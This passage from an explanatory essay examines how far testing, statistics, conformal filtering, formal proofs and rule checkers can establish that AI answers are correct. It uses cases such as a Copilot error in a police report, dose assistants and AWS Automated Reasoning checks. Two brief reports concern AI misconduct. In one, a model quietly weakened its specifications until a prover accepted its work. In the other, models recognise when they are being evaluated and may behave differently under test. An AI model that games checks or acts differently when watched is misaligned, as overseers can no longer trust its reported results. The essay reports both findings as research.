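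The committee has also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Even careful testing of the AI systems a police force approves will not cover an unapproved tool that a member of staff opens in a browser. The sentence about West Ham looked like any other sentence in a police report when it reached the advisory group.

The IOPC is now investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a member of staff. The member of staff is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and then done nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has made no findings of misconduct.

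This was also an easy case by the standards of the previous section. Football fixtures are public and the claim was either true or false, so checking it required no judgement about contested politics or about which facts to include. Any reliable list of results could have served as an oracle, but nobody consulted one.

### What newer models have changed

Newer systems make some of these failures less often. The BBC's results improved between its two rounds. In legal research, the general-purpose ChatGPT of late 2025 did about as well as specialised products and better than lawyers. In the earlier Stanford test, GPT-4 had hallucinated in its answers to more than two-fifths of the questions. The two legal tests used different questions and scoring, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but the GPT-4 figure can't be assumed to describe current models.

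The evidence of improvement is weaker for sourcing, which was the most common serious fault in the news study, and for omissions, which made up most of the medical errors. Better information about the world does not automatically fix either problem, because a model can give the right answer but cite the wrong article, or leave out liver disease even when it can describe the disease correctly. A better model also would not necessarily close the gap between its own accuracy and that of its users.

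People also keep using outdated systems. An invented citation that a court finds in October 2026 may have come from a two-year-old model, or from a free version with no access to a legal database. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report that its newest model rarely invents cases while judges still find invented cases every day.

### Rare errors with severe consequences

These averages all give each wrong answer the same weight, or sort errors into a few broad classes, which can badly mislead a hospital. Suppose one dose assistant answers 3 per cent of questions wrongly, always with a dose slightly below the permitted maximum. Another answers only 1 per cent wrongly, so it ranks higher on error rate, but one in ten of its errors is a tenfold overdose. If nurses ask 50,000 questions a year, the first assistant makes 1,500 mistakes, few of them serious, while the second makes 500, of which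 50 could kill someone.

Wu and colleagues found that a model's scores on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability only partly predict how safe its advice is. The correlation between those scores and safety in their cases was between 0.61 and 0.64, where 1 would mean that the scores predicted safety perfectly. A hospital that chooses a model with high scores could therefore still get one that gives dangerous advice more often than its rivals.

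The severity of an error also depends on how the answer is used. If a football fan asks Copilot about Maccabi's last match in England and gets the fictitious one, the error will probably do little harm. The same sentence in a police report helped to mislead a public body and Parliament. Testing the model alone would not distinguish the two cases, because the wording and the probability of error could be identical in both.

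The hospital would need a separate rate for overdoses to compare its two assistants. The second assistant's rate is one in 1,000 answers, so a test of about 200 questions, like the Stanford one, would have roughly an 82 per cent chance of containing no overdose.

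## How much assurance can testing and statistics give?

A test in which the dose assistant makes no mistakes still tells the hospital something, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose the assistant answers each question wrongly with probability p, independently of the others, and the test questions are a random sample of what nurses ask. The chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

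(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the assistant answers all 3,000 questions correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 1,000. The 95 per cent means that if the true error rate were above the bound, the assistant would make no errors on a test of this length less than one time in twenty.

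At that rate, a public chatbot that answers a million questions a day would get 1,000 of them wrong, and its developer could still truthfully report a perfect score on 3,000 test questions.

If the test produces errors, statisticians use the Clopper–Pearson interval. For x errors in n answers, its one-sided upper limit is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing x or fewer errors is 5 per cent. One error in 3,000 answers raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per 1,000, and three errors raise it to about 2.6. Nazeri and colleagues apply the two-sided version to language models. It splits the 5 per cent between a lower and an upper limit, so a test with no errors gives a slightly higher upper limit of about 3.7/n. Their interval covers only one prompt, as do the exact bounds from exploring the tree of possible outputs.

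### The cost of a stronger claim

To bound the error rate at one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million correct answers and no wrong ones. A pharmacist who marked one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly one in a million would fail this test 95 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of no more than about one in 58 million.

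Engineers of flight-control software had run into the same problem by 1993, when two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The paper considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

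Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Butler and Finelli quote the software reliability specialist Bev Littlewood, who wrote that even if a system reached such a level, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time."

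Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) about what a record without errors implies about future performance. In a simple version, a tester starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. After n correct answers, the probability that the next m are also correct is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 correct answers, the chance of another 3,000 without an error is about one half, and the chance of another million is 0.3 per cent. A tester who wants to claim more must start with strong confidence in the system, and that confidence must come from evidence other than the test.

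These arguments do not rule out all statistical claims about software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run one in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their target. They set this exception aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second.

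A language model comes closer to the exception than an autopilot does, because a developer can run many copies at once to collect 3 million answers quickly. But as Butler and Finelli point out, the tester must also determine whether each answer is right, and for free text this takes longer than collecting the answers. An automatic marker would remove the delay, but the reliability of the result would then depend on the marker's accuracy.

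Testing is practical for more modest claims. A hospital that wants to know whether the assistant errs less than once in 100 answers needs only 300 correct answers in a row. The bigger problem is that language models and their users often break the assumptions behind 3/n.

### Why the true error rate can exceed the bound

The test questions may not resemble the real ones. Suppose 2 per cent of nurses' questions involve two medicines at once, the test contains none of these, and the assistant gets them all wrong. Even if its error rate on the other questions is within the bound of 1 in 1,000, its overall error rate could be about 2.1 per cent, 21 times the bound. People trying to get a wrong answer are an extreme case, because they don't pick their questions at random.

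Errors also come in clusters. A tester might reach 3,000 questions by asking about 300 medicines in ten different wordings each. If the wording doesn't affect whether the assistant gets a medicine's dose right, the test amounts to 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Clustering also makes the consequences worse, because every hospital that uses the same model gets the same wrong dose, whereas pharmacists in different hospitals tend to make different mistakes.

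When the provider replaces the model, the hospital strictly speaking has to repeat all its testing. Retraining a language model can change any of its answers, including ones that were right before, so the old results count as evidence only if there is reason to think the two versions behave alike. A programmer who corrects one line of the lookup program, by contrast, can work out which outputs the change affects.

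The bound also depends on the people who mark the answers. If they miss one error in five at random, it rises only from 1.0 to 1.25 per 1,000. But if they all share a mistaken belief about a drug, no number of questions will reveal the errors that match that belief. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) found extensive errors in earlier factuality labels by paid crowd-workers and decided to label their own data.

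Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish the two in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. These results are from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

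The experiment measured whether models recognise a test, but not whether they then answer differently. Recognising a test cannot supply a dose the model never learned, but it could make the model more cautious than it is on the ward, for example by adding more warnings or declining more doubtful questions. The 3/n bound would then describe only the cautious behaviour. A hospital can reduce this risk by sampling questions that nurses have already asked and marking the answers they received at the time. The test questions will then also resemble the ones nurses ask in practice, at least until those change.

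### Filtering answers to meet a target

These methods measure the error rate of a model's unaltered answers. Mohri and Hashimoto instead change the answers to meet an error rate the user has chosen. Their method, conformal factuality, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses examples with known answers to set a threshold. It provides a coverage guarantee, meaning that outputs are correct at least a chosen share of the time under stated assumptions about the data.

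The program splits an answer into separate claims and scores each for how likely it is to be true. Any scoring method will do, such as asking the model how confident it is, or generating five alternative answers and counting how many contain the same claim. The program then keeps only the claims that score above a threshold and merges them into a new answer.

To set the threshold, the hospital needs calibration questions, whose answers a pharmacist has marked claim by claim. For one of them, the assistant's answer might contain these claims, with invented scores:

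| Claim | Score | Pharmacist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours | 0.95 | True |
| They should leave at least four hours between doses | 0.88 | True |
| Alcohol makes no difference to the risk | 0.61 | False |
| People with liver disease should take less | 0.55 | True |

The important number, r, is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, which is 0.61 here. A threshold of 0.61 or more removes every false claim from this answer, while a lower one leaves in the false claim about alcohol. If an answer has no false claims, r is zero.

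Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration questions and wants 90 per cent of filtered answers to be free of false claims. It sorts the 99 values of r from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as its threshold. If the 90th value is 0.72, the assistant deletes every claim that scores 0.72 or less from then on.

The guarantee follows from counting. When a nurse asks a new question, its answer also has an r, which nobody knows. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its r is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With probability 90/100, it is no higher than the 90th calibration value, and then the filter removes every false claim. In general, for n calibration questions and a permitted error rate α, the theorem is:

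1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit requires *exchangeability*, which means that any order of the n + 1 questions is as likely as any other. The theorem holds regardless of how the model works or how good the scores are. It would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then have to delete many true claims along with the false ones.

"True" here means that the pharmacist, or whoever serves as the oracle, accepts the claim. The number of calibration questions, n, also limits the target, since α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 questions the hospital can promise at most 99 per cent, and to promise at most one error in a million it would need 999,999. So conformal factuality doesn't avoid the heavy testing requirement that Butler and Finelli described.

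The probability is also an average over all the sets of calibration questions the hospital might have drawn. Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. They repeatedly split each group of 50 in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of correct answers was very close to the target on average, but the standard deviation between splits was about 9 percentage points. With 99 calibration questions, the standard deviation due to the choice of those questions would be about 3 points.

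When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, fewer than a third were entirely correct. The filter raised this to about 80 per cent and kept around half of the claims. On ordinary search queries, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of entirely correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing a tenth. In a typical case, it cut a paragraph on the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to two sentences about who he was and when he was born and died.

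### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions, or when the provider replaces the model. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used claims written by GPT-4 to set the threshold, then used that threshold to filter answers from smaller open models. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods seemed to withstand the change with one model but not with another.

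In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible falsehoods. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply as the number of falsehoods rose. Adding enough falsehoods of the same kind to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. Adding too few left the share well below the target. A hospital would therefore have to know in advance how often its model will err on new questions, which is much of what it wanted the method to control.

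A subtler change in the questions, such as an increase in difficulty, can also make a filter miss its target. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) calibrated their improved filter on medical questions that models find easy and tested it on harder ones. They aimed for 80 per cent of answers to be free of false claims, but the result was between 65 and 77 per cent, depending on the group of questions. When they reweighted the calibration questions to resemble the new ones, the range rose to 75–84 per cent. Reweighting needs a sample of the new questions but no marked answers to them, so a hospital could do it fairly easily. It cannot help with kinds of question that are missing from the calibration set.

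### An average is a weak promise to one nurse

Even when exchangeability holds, a 90 per cent guarantee applies only to the average across all questions. The assistant could meet it by answering every question about common medicines correctly and every question about rare ones wrongly, provided that questions about rare medicines make up no more than a tenth of the total. A nurse who asked about a rare medicine would then always get a wrong answer, even though the guarantee held.

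In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) measured how much the success rate of a related method can vary between groups of questions. The method returns a set of possible answers and succeeds if at least one is right. On general-knowledge questions with a target of 75 per cent, the standard version succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time overall, but only 56.7 per cent of the time in the harder of two groups. On school mathematics problems with a target of 95 per cent, it succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time overall and 79.9 per cent in the worst of five groups.

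Earlier mathematical work, which Ye and colleagues cite, proves that no method can give an exact guarantee for each question without further assumptions. They therefore let the threshold vary with an estimate of how hard the question is. This raised the result for the harder general-knowledge group from 56.7 to 74.6 per cent, but made the sets of answers slightly larger. In the worst mathematics group, their best version reached 88.8 per cent, still short of 95.

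A hospital could similarly calibrate separately for children's doses, or for patients with liver disease. Each group needs its own calibration questions, and the guarantee still holds only on average within the group. The groups where errors are most dangerous may have the fewest examples.

### What the filter deletes

Noh and colleagues also compared their own filter with the original and with a 2024 refinement by Cherian and colleagues, on a set of medical questions and a set of biographies. The table shows the percentage of claims that each filter kept.

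| Data and target | Original filter | 2024 refinement | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 80% | 6 | 56 | 71 |
| Medical questions, 90% | 2 | 31 | 50 |
| Medical questions, 95% | 1 | 18 | 30 |
| Biographies, 80% | 2 | 19 | 43 |
| Biographies, 90% | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| Biographies, 95% | 1 | 6 | 13 |

The first column comes from researchers with a rival method, and its figure at 80 per cent is far lower than the half of claims that Mohri and Hashimoto kept at that level in their own test on biographies. The two teams used different data, which may explain part of the gap. The trend within each column is more reliable. Moving from 80 to 95 per cent made even the newest filter discard more than half of the claims it had kept, and 95 per cent still allows one answer in 20 to contain a false claim.

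Chen and colleagues likewise found that many answers were empty or uninformative at high targets. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the usual measure. They propose additional measures, including whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. Better scores reduce the loss of information, but a larger scoring model does not necessarily produce them. In their tests, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

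The filter can delete claims but cannot add them. This matters a great deal in medicine, where most of the errors Wu and colleagues counted were omissions. With the threshold at 0.72, the filter removes the false claim about alcohol from the answer about paracetamol, but it also removes the true one about liver disease, which scored only 0.55. The remaining answer is accurate and counts as a success, but it could harm a patient with liver disease. If the program splits "adults can take 4 grams unless they have liver disease" into two claims and deletes the second, the first changes meaning because it now appears to apply to all adults.

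The theorem extends from separate claims to the finished text only under an extra assumption. Mohri and Hashimoto treat a text as factual exactly when each of its claims is, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes. They also assume that merging the remaining claims neither adds nor removes anything, but they have GPT-4 do the merging. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that this step reintroduces the risk of fabricated claims, and proposes instead building the guarantee into how the model samples its answer. A hospital could avoid the problem more simply by showing the nurse the remaining claims as a list.

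### Declining to answer

A system can decline a whole question when its confidence is too low, instead of deleting claims. When Ye and colleagues took only Llama 3 8B's top-rated answer to each general-knowledge question, it was right 73.4 per cent of the time. With a looser target of 65 per cent, the standard version of their method returned an average of 0.78 answers per question, so it must have declined at least 22 per cent of the questions. It gave a right answer to 64.5 per cent of all questions, so at least 83 per cent of the sets of answers it returned contained a right one, compared with 73.4 per cent when it answered every question. Llama 3 8B is small and old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the trade-off between answering more questions and being right more often applies to newer ones too.

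A hospital can check such a system with the 3/n rule, as long as it sets the confidence threshold first and counts only the questions the assistant answers. If the assistant declines 40 per cent of questions, the hospital must ask 5,000 to get 3,000 answers. The bound does not cover the other 2,000, for which the nurse has to look elsewhere.

The gain depends on the confidence score being low when the model is wrong. A common approach is to ask the same question several times and decline to answer if the answers disagree. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's errors when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It misses errors that the model repeats every time.

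Asking several models helps somewhat. Noh and colleagues found that three models often disagreed about which claims in a set of medical answers were false, and combining their scores let the filter keep more claims. If two models each gave a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same question once in a million. Butler and Finelli rejected multiplying failure rates this way for programs written by separate teams, because no feasible experiment could show that the programs fail independently at such low rates. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if a wrong dose appears on enough web pages, two models may well both give it.

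## Can individual answers be proved correct?

Mathematicians can use a language model without verifying the model itself if they ask it for a proof along with its answer and run the proof through a small program that they have good reason to trust. This is a better check than asking a second model. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one that is written out in full is routine. The model can be wrong most of the time without doing any harm, because the program rejects its wrong proofs.

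### Proofs from an untrusted author

Lean is a proof assistant that many mathematicians use. Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. She first states this in Lean's formal language, where "n is even" means that n = 2k for some whole number k. A language model then proposes a proof: if a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(j + k). Lean's small core, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident the author sounds. If the model had written 2jk instead of 2(j + k), the kernel would have rejected the step.

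A proof can assume extra axioms, so the user should still ask Lean to list the ones it relies on. She also has to read the statement and its definitions. If "even" were defined as equal to 2k for some real number k, every number would be even, and Lean would accept a correct proof even though the theorem was useless.

A checked proof leaves the reader with less to verify. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that the results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The subjects include the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which few people are qualified to referee. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can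 run the checker and spend her time on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Otherwise, she has to go through the whole argument line by line.

### From theorems to company rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that applies the same idea to ordinary business documents. It became generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. A language model first turns a policy document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, other language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then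 tests whether the conclusion follows.

The earlier example of parental leave after 12 months' service works here too, with a second rule that excludes contractors. Let E mean that the person is an employee rather than a contractor, m the months of service, and L that the person may take leave. The rules become:

Rule 1: if E and m ≥ 12, then L.
Rule 2: if not E, then not L.

The solver would classify four possible answers from a chatbot as follows:

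| Chatbot's answer | Premises | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have been an employee for 14 months, so you can take leave." | E, m = 14 | L | Valid |
| "You have been a contractor for 14 months, so you can take leave." | not E, m = 14 | L | Invalid |
| "You have worked here for 14 months, so you can take leave." | m = 14 | L | Satisfiable |
| "You have been an employee for 8 months, so you can't take leave." | E, m = 8 | not L | Satisfiable |

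For the first answer, the solver searches for a case in which the premises and both rules hold but the conclusion is false. Rule 1 excludes every such case, so the answer is proved. "Satisfiable" means the answer could be true or false. For the third answer, the solver returns one case of each kind, an employee who may take leave and a contractor who may not. The chatbot can use these cases to ask the right question.

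The fourth result would surprise a personnel officer, who reads the first rule as "only employees with at least 12 months' service". The formal version specifies who may take leave but doesn't determine whether employees with shorter service may. Somebody has to notice this gap and add a rule.

Solvers can beat language models at this sort of reasoning when rules interact. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, with a low-season rate, a discount for older visitors, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy cheaply but that reduce the discount. An older visitor with $35.40 asks whether she can get in during the low season, and a chatbot tells her she can't. Without credits she would have to pay $35.75, but the solver found that she could get in for just under $35.34 by buying $15 worth of credits for $9. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the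 chatbot's answer.

The translation has no such guarantee, so the service has three language models translate each answer separately, and the solver compares the results. By default, if the three translations don't agree in meaning, the service reports the translation as ambiguous and gives no verdict on the answer.

### What "99 per cent" measures

Amazon advertises the service as having up to 99% verification accuracy. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't explain how the company measured that figure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% claim.

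The closest figure in the research is what An and colleagues call soundness, which is 100 minus the percentage of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The word usually means that a checker never certifies anything false. They tested 563 answers to questions about 59 documents, about two-thirds of them correct, and ran each answer through the service three times. Of the 1,689 decisions, 179 were approvals, and 10 of those were wrong. The table compares the service with a simpler method, in which three language models judge the answer directly and all have to approve it.

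| Measure | Amazon's service | Three language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness": 100% minus wrong approvals as a share of all decisions | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Precision: share of approved answers that were correct | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Recall: share of correct answers that were approved | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that were right | 42.4% | 52.9% |

A checker that rejected every answer would score 100 per cent on the first measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose the first measure because their customers run chatbots and want to know how often a request will get a wrong approval. Someone reading an approved answer needs the second measure, by which about one approval in 18 was wrong. The service's accuracy, in the everyday sense, was 42.4 per cent, because it withheld approval from 85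 per cent of the correct answers.

A third of the benchmark's answers were wrong, so in this respect it is harsher than ordinary use. If a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time and the service performs as it did in the test, the service will approve about one answer in seven, and about 0.6 per cent of the approved answers will be wrong. That is a worthwhile improvement on the chatbot's own error rate of 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's errors resemble those in the benchmark, which the researchers made mechanically by removing or swapping conditions. They concede that real errors may differ. The dataset is also private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

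Compared with language models acting as judges, formal logic raised the precision of approvals by only two percentage points. With only 10 wrong approvals, that difference could easily be due to chance. Formal logic also approved fewer than half as many correct answers. However, it leaves a record of the rules behind each verdict that a person can inspect, and the judges provide nothing equivalent.

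Amazon's service did better when people corrected the rules. In the test above, nobody had reviewed the automatic translations of the documents into rules. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, 2 of the service's 13 approvals were wrong before people reviewed the rules, and none of its 20 approvals were wrong afterwards. Recall rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and the review took several person-hours. However, 20 correct approvals are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14 per cent, and the reviewers had used some of the test questions during the review.

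### The right verdict on the wrong sentence

Most of the remaining risk lies in formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into logic. Turning logic into readable English is fairly easy, but the reverse has long been difficult for people as well as machines, as Brunello, Geatti and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* To let reviewers who don't know logic check the formalisation, Amazon turns each rule back into English with a fixed template instead of a language model, which could distort the rule.

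The airline's policy shows the kind of translation error reviewers have to look for. It first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions in a later section, including passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The automatic translation made both passages into absolute rules. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that she could have a refund, the service reported her situation as impossible, because one rule granted the refund and the other denied it. This contradiction alerted reviewers to the error. If the translation had omitted the exception, the solver would have found no contradiction and would have declared the correct answer invalid.

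The policy also provided for a refund after a five-hour delay, but did not make clear whether passengers who had travelled anyway could claim it. No translator can resolve this ambiguity, because the airline never settled the question in writing.

Other mistakes don't show up in the solver's output. If the translation of the leave policy turns "at least 12 months" into m ≤ 12, the solver will reason correctly from that rule and prove that an employee with eight months' service may take leave. A developer might test the translation by asking whether the rules allow at least one employee to take leave, but both the correct rule and the reversed one pass that test.

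*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), by eight researchers, five of whom work at AWS, studies mistakes of this kind. It calls a translation unfaithful if it gives the same verdict as a reference translation but isn't logically equivalent to it. A solver tests for equivalence by looking for a case that satisfies one version and violates the other. An employee with 14 months' service and no right to leave satisfies the reversed rule but violates the correct one, so the two aren't equivalent. Of 950 translations that language models produced for 197 problems, 260 (27 per cent) had the expected verdict but the wrong meaning. The researchers assembled this set to test ways of detecting errors, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often translators fail in ordinary use.

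The equivalence test needs a correct translation to compare with, and a user who already had one would not need the translator. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to judge a translation from the original text alone. Given one correct and one unfaithful translation, it scored the correct one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for voting among five translations and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, for the solver's verdict alone. Using this judge will catch many more mistakes, but nobody has verified it, so the proof still depends on trusting a language model.

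### How well models write specifications

Programmers face the same problem when they ask a language model to state what a program should do. Li and Song (2026) write in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* that automated verifiers "do not prove vague intentions; they prove explicit claims." A specification can be too permissive. Suppose a program must sort every third item in a list and leave the rest in place. If the specification requires only that every third item be in ascending order and that the rest stay in place, a program can satisfy it by replacing every third item with zero. A correct specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

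In CLEVER, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues published in 2025, a model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to one written by people. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, object that success rates are very low and that a failure is hard to interpret, because the specification may be right and the proof too difficult. Their own benchmark, COINS, tests specifications on individual examples instead. A model writes a specification in Rocq for each of 164 small programming problems. The researchers then try to prove that the specification accepts each known correct output, of which there are about 756 per problem, and each of ten incorrect ones. It passes if they can prove this for every correct output and for none of the incorrect ones.

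Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications that passed for 46 of the 164 problems, or 28 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1, the weakest of the six models, scored 1.2 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all six. The scores also understate how good the specifications were, because a good specification failed if the language model could not write the proof. When Yang and colleagues tested the correct outputs against specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model could complete the proofs for only 50 of the 164. Gemini's 46 should therefore be compared with roughly 50 rather than 164. The benchmark mainly shows that even on short textbook problems, nobody can yet confirm most specifications automatically, whoever wrote them.

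Larger programs are harder still to verify. Li and Song cite a benchmark on which models verified only 3.69 per cent of programs made up of several functions, though the same models had verified more than 58 per cent of single functions. They propose leaving specifications in English and letting a language model do the checking too, which makes specifications easier to write but gives up the trusted checker.

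A model that writes both the specification and the proof can also make its task easier by weakening the specification. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python programs into a verification language, add specifications, and revise its work until an automatic prover accepted it. When the model couldn't prove a complex requirement, it used the simplest one available instead. Ten programs are too few to show how common this is, but the remedy is easy. A person, or at least a different system, should set the specification before the proof begins.

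### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has rebuilt one of its programmes around this division between generating and checking. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. When the programme began in 2024, its leaders hoped to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. They also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

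Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the programme changed course because AI improved faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme had set aside £18 million for training specialised models. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have funded none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire the same skills. ARIA moved the money into open-source tools that let many AI agents produce code, hardware designs and control systems, along with proofs that a small trusted checker accepts.

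Cybersecurity comes first. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for the internet links on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend. Ammann, who succeeded him, hopes to extend the work later to energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices. The programme ends in 2027, and ARIA has already cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems, so others may have to do much of this later work.

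Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds research on how people can review both. The programme's possible applications don't include a chatbot that answers open questions. The closest is a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model. For models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A proof could then show that a forecast follows from its assumptions about how a disease spreads, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

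### Questions a checker can settle

The strategy works for mathematics and precisely stated properties of programs, where a proof needs no facts about the outside world. It also works for questions that written rules decide once the user supplies the facts, such as eligibility for leave, refunds under a fixed policy, and many tax thresholds. A company can spread the cost of reviewing the rules over thousands of questions, as long as the rules don't change too often. Public agencies could use it for some of what they tell citizens, although *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) observes that existing systems depend on experts to write every rule by hand and keep it up to date.

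Part of the dose assistant's work fits this description. Suppose the hospital's rules allow 4 grams of paracetamol a day for an adult without liver disease and a lower maximum for an adult with it. If the assistant answers that an adult can take 4 grams a day, the solver finds a counterexample, a patient with liver disease, and returns "satisfiable". The assistant can then add the missing condition, which a filter that deletes doubtful claims could not do. But the check detects a missing condition only if the rules include it. If the rules have no variable for other medicines that contain paracetamol, the solver will approve an answer that ignores those medicines.

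The solver also takes the user's facts as given. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid.

Automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations or predict future events, and it doesn't suit subjective decisions, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025). A developer can make a vague rule checkable, for example by replacing "within a reasonable time" with "within 14 days", but this changes the rule, so only somebody with authority over the policy should do it.

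Most answers about events cannot be proved, because no set of rules implies them. The laws of football don't determine whether Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham in November 2023. If a programmer added a list of fixtures to the rules, the solver would reject the false match in the police report, but that result would depend on somebody having found a reliable list and copied it correctly.

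## Do citations and human review catch the errors?

When no set of rules settles a question, a system can still cite a source that does, such as a list of football fixtures. Like a Lean proof, a citation lets a reader check a claim without trusting the model. But while Lean checks every step of a proof, a citation helps catch errors only if someone reads the source.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The invented cases in court filings fail on the first. A working link shows that a source exists, but the source may still fail on the other two.

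### Two measures of support

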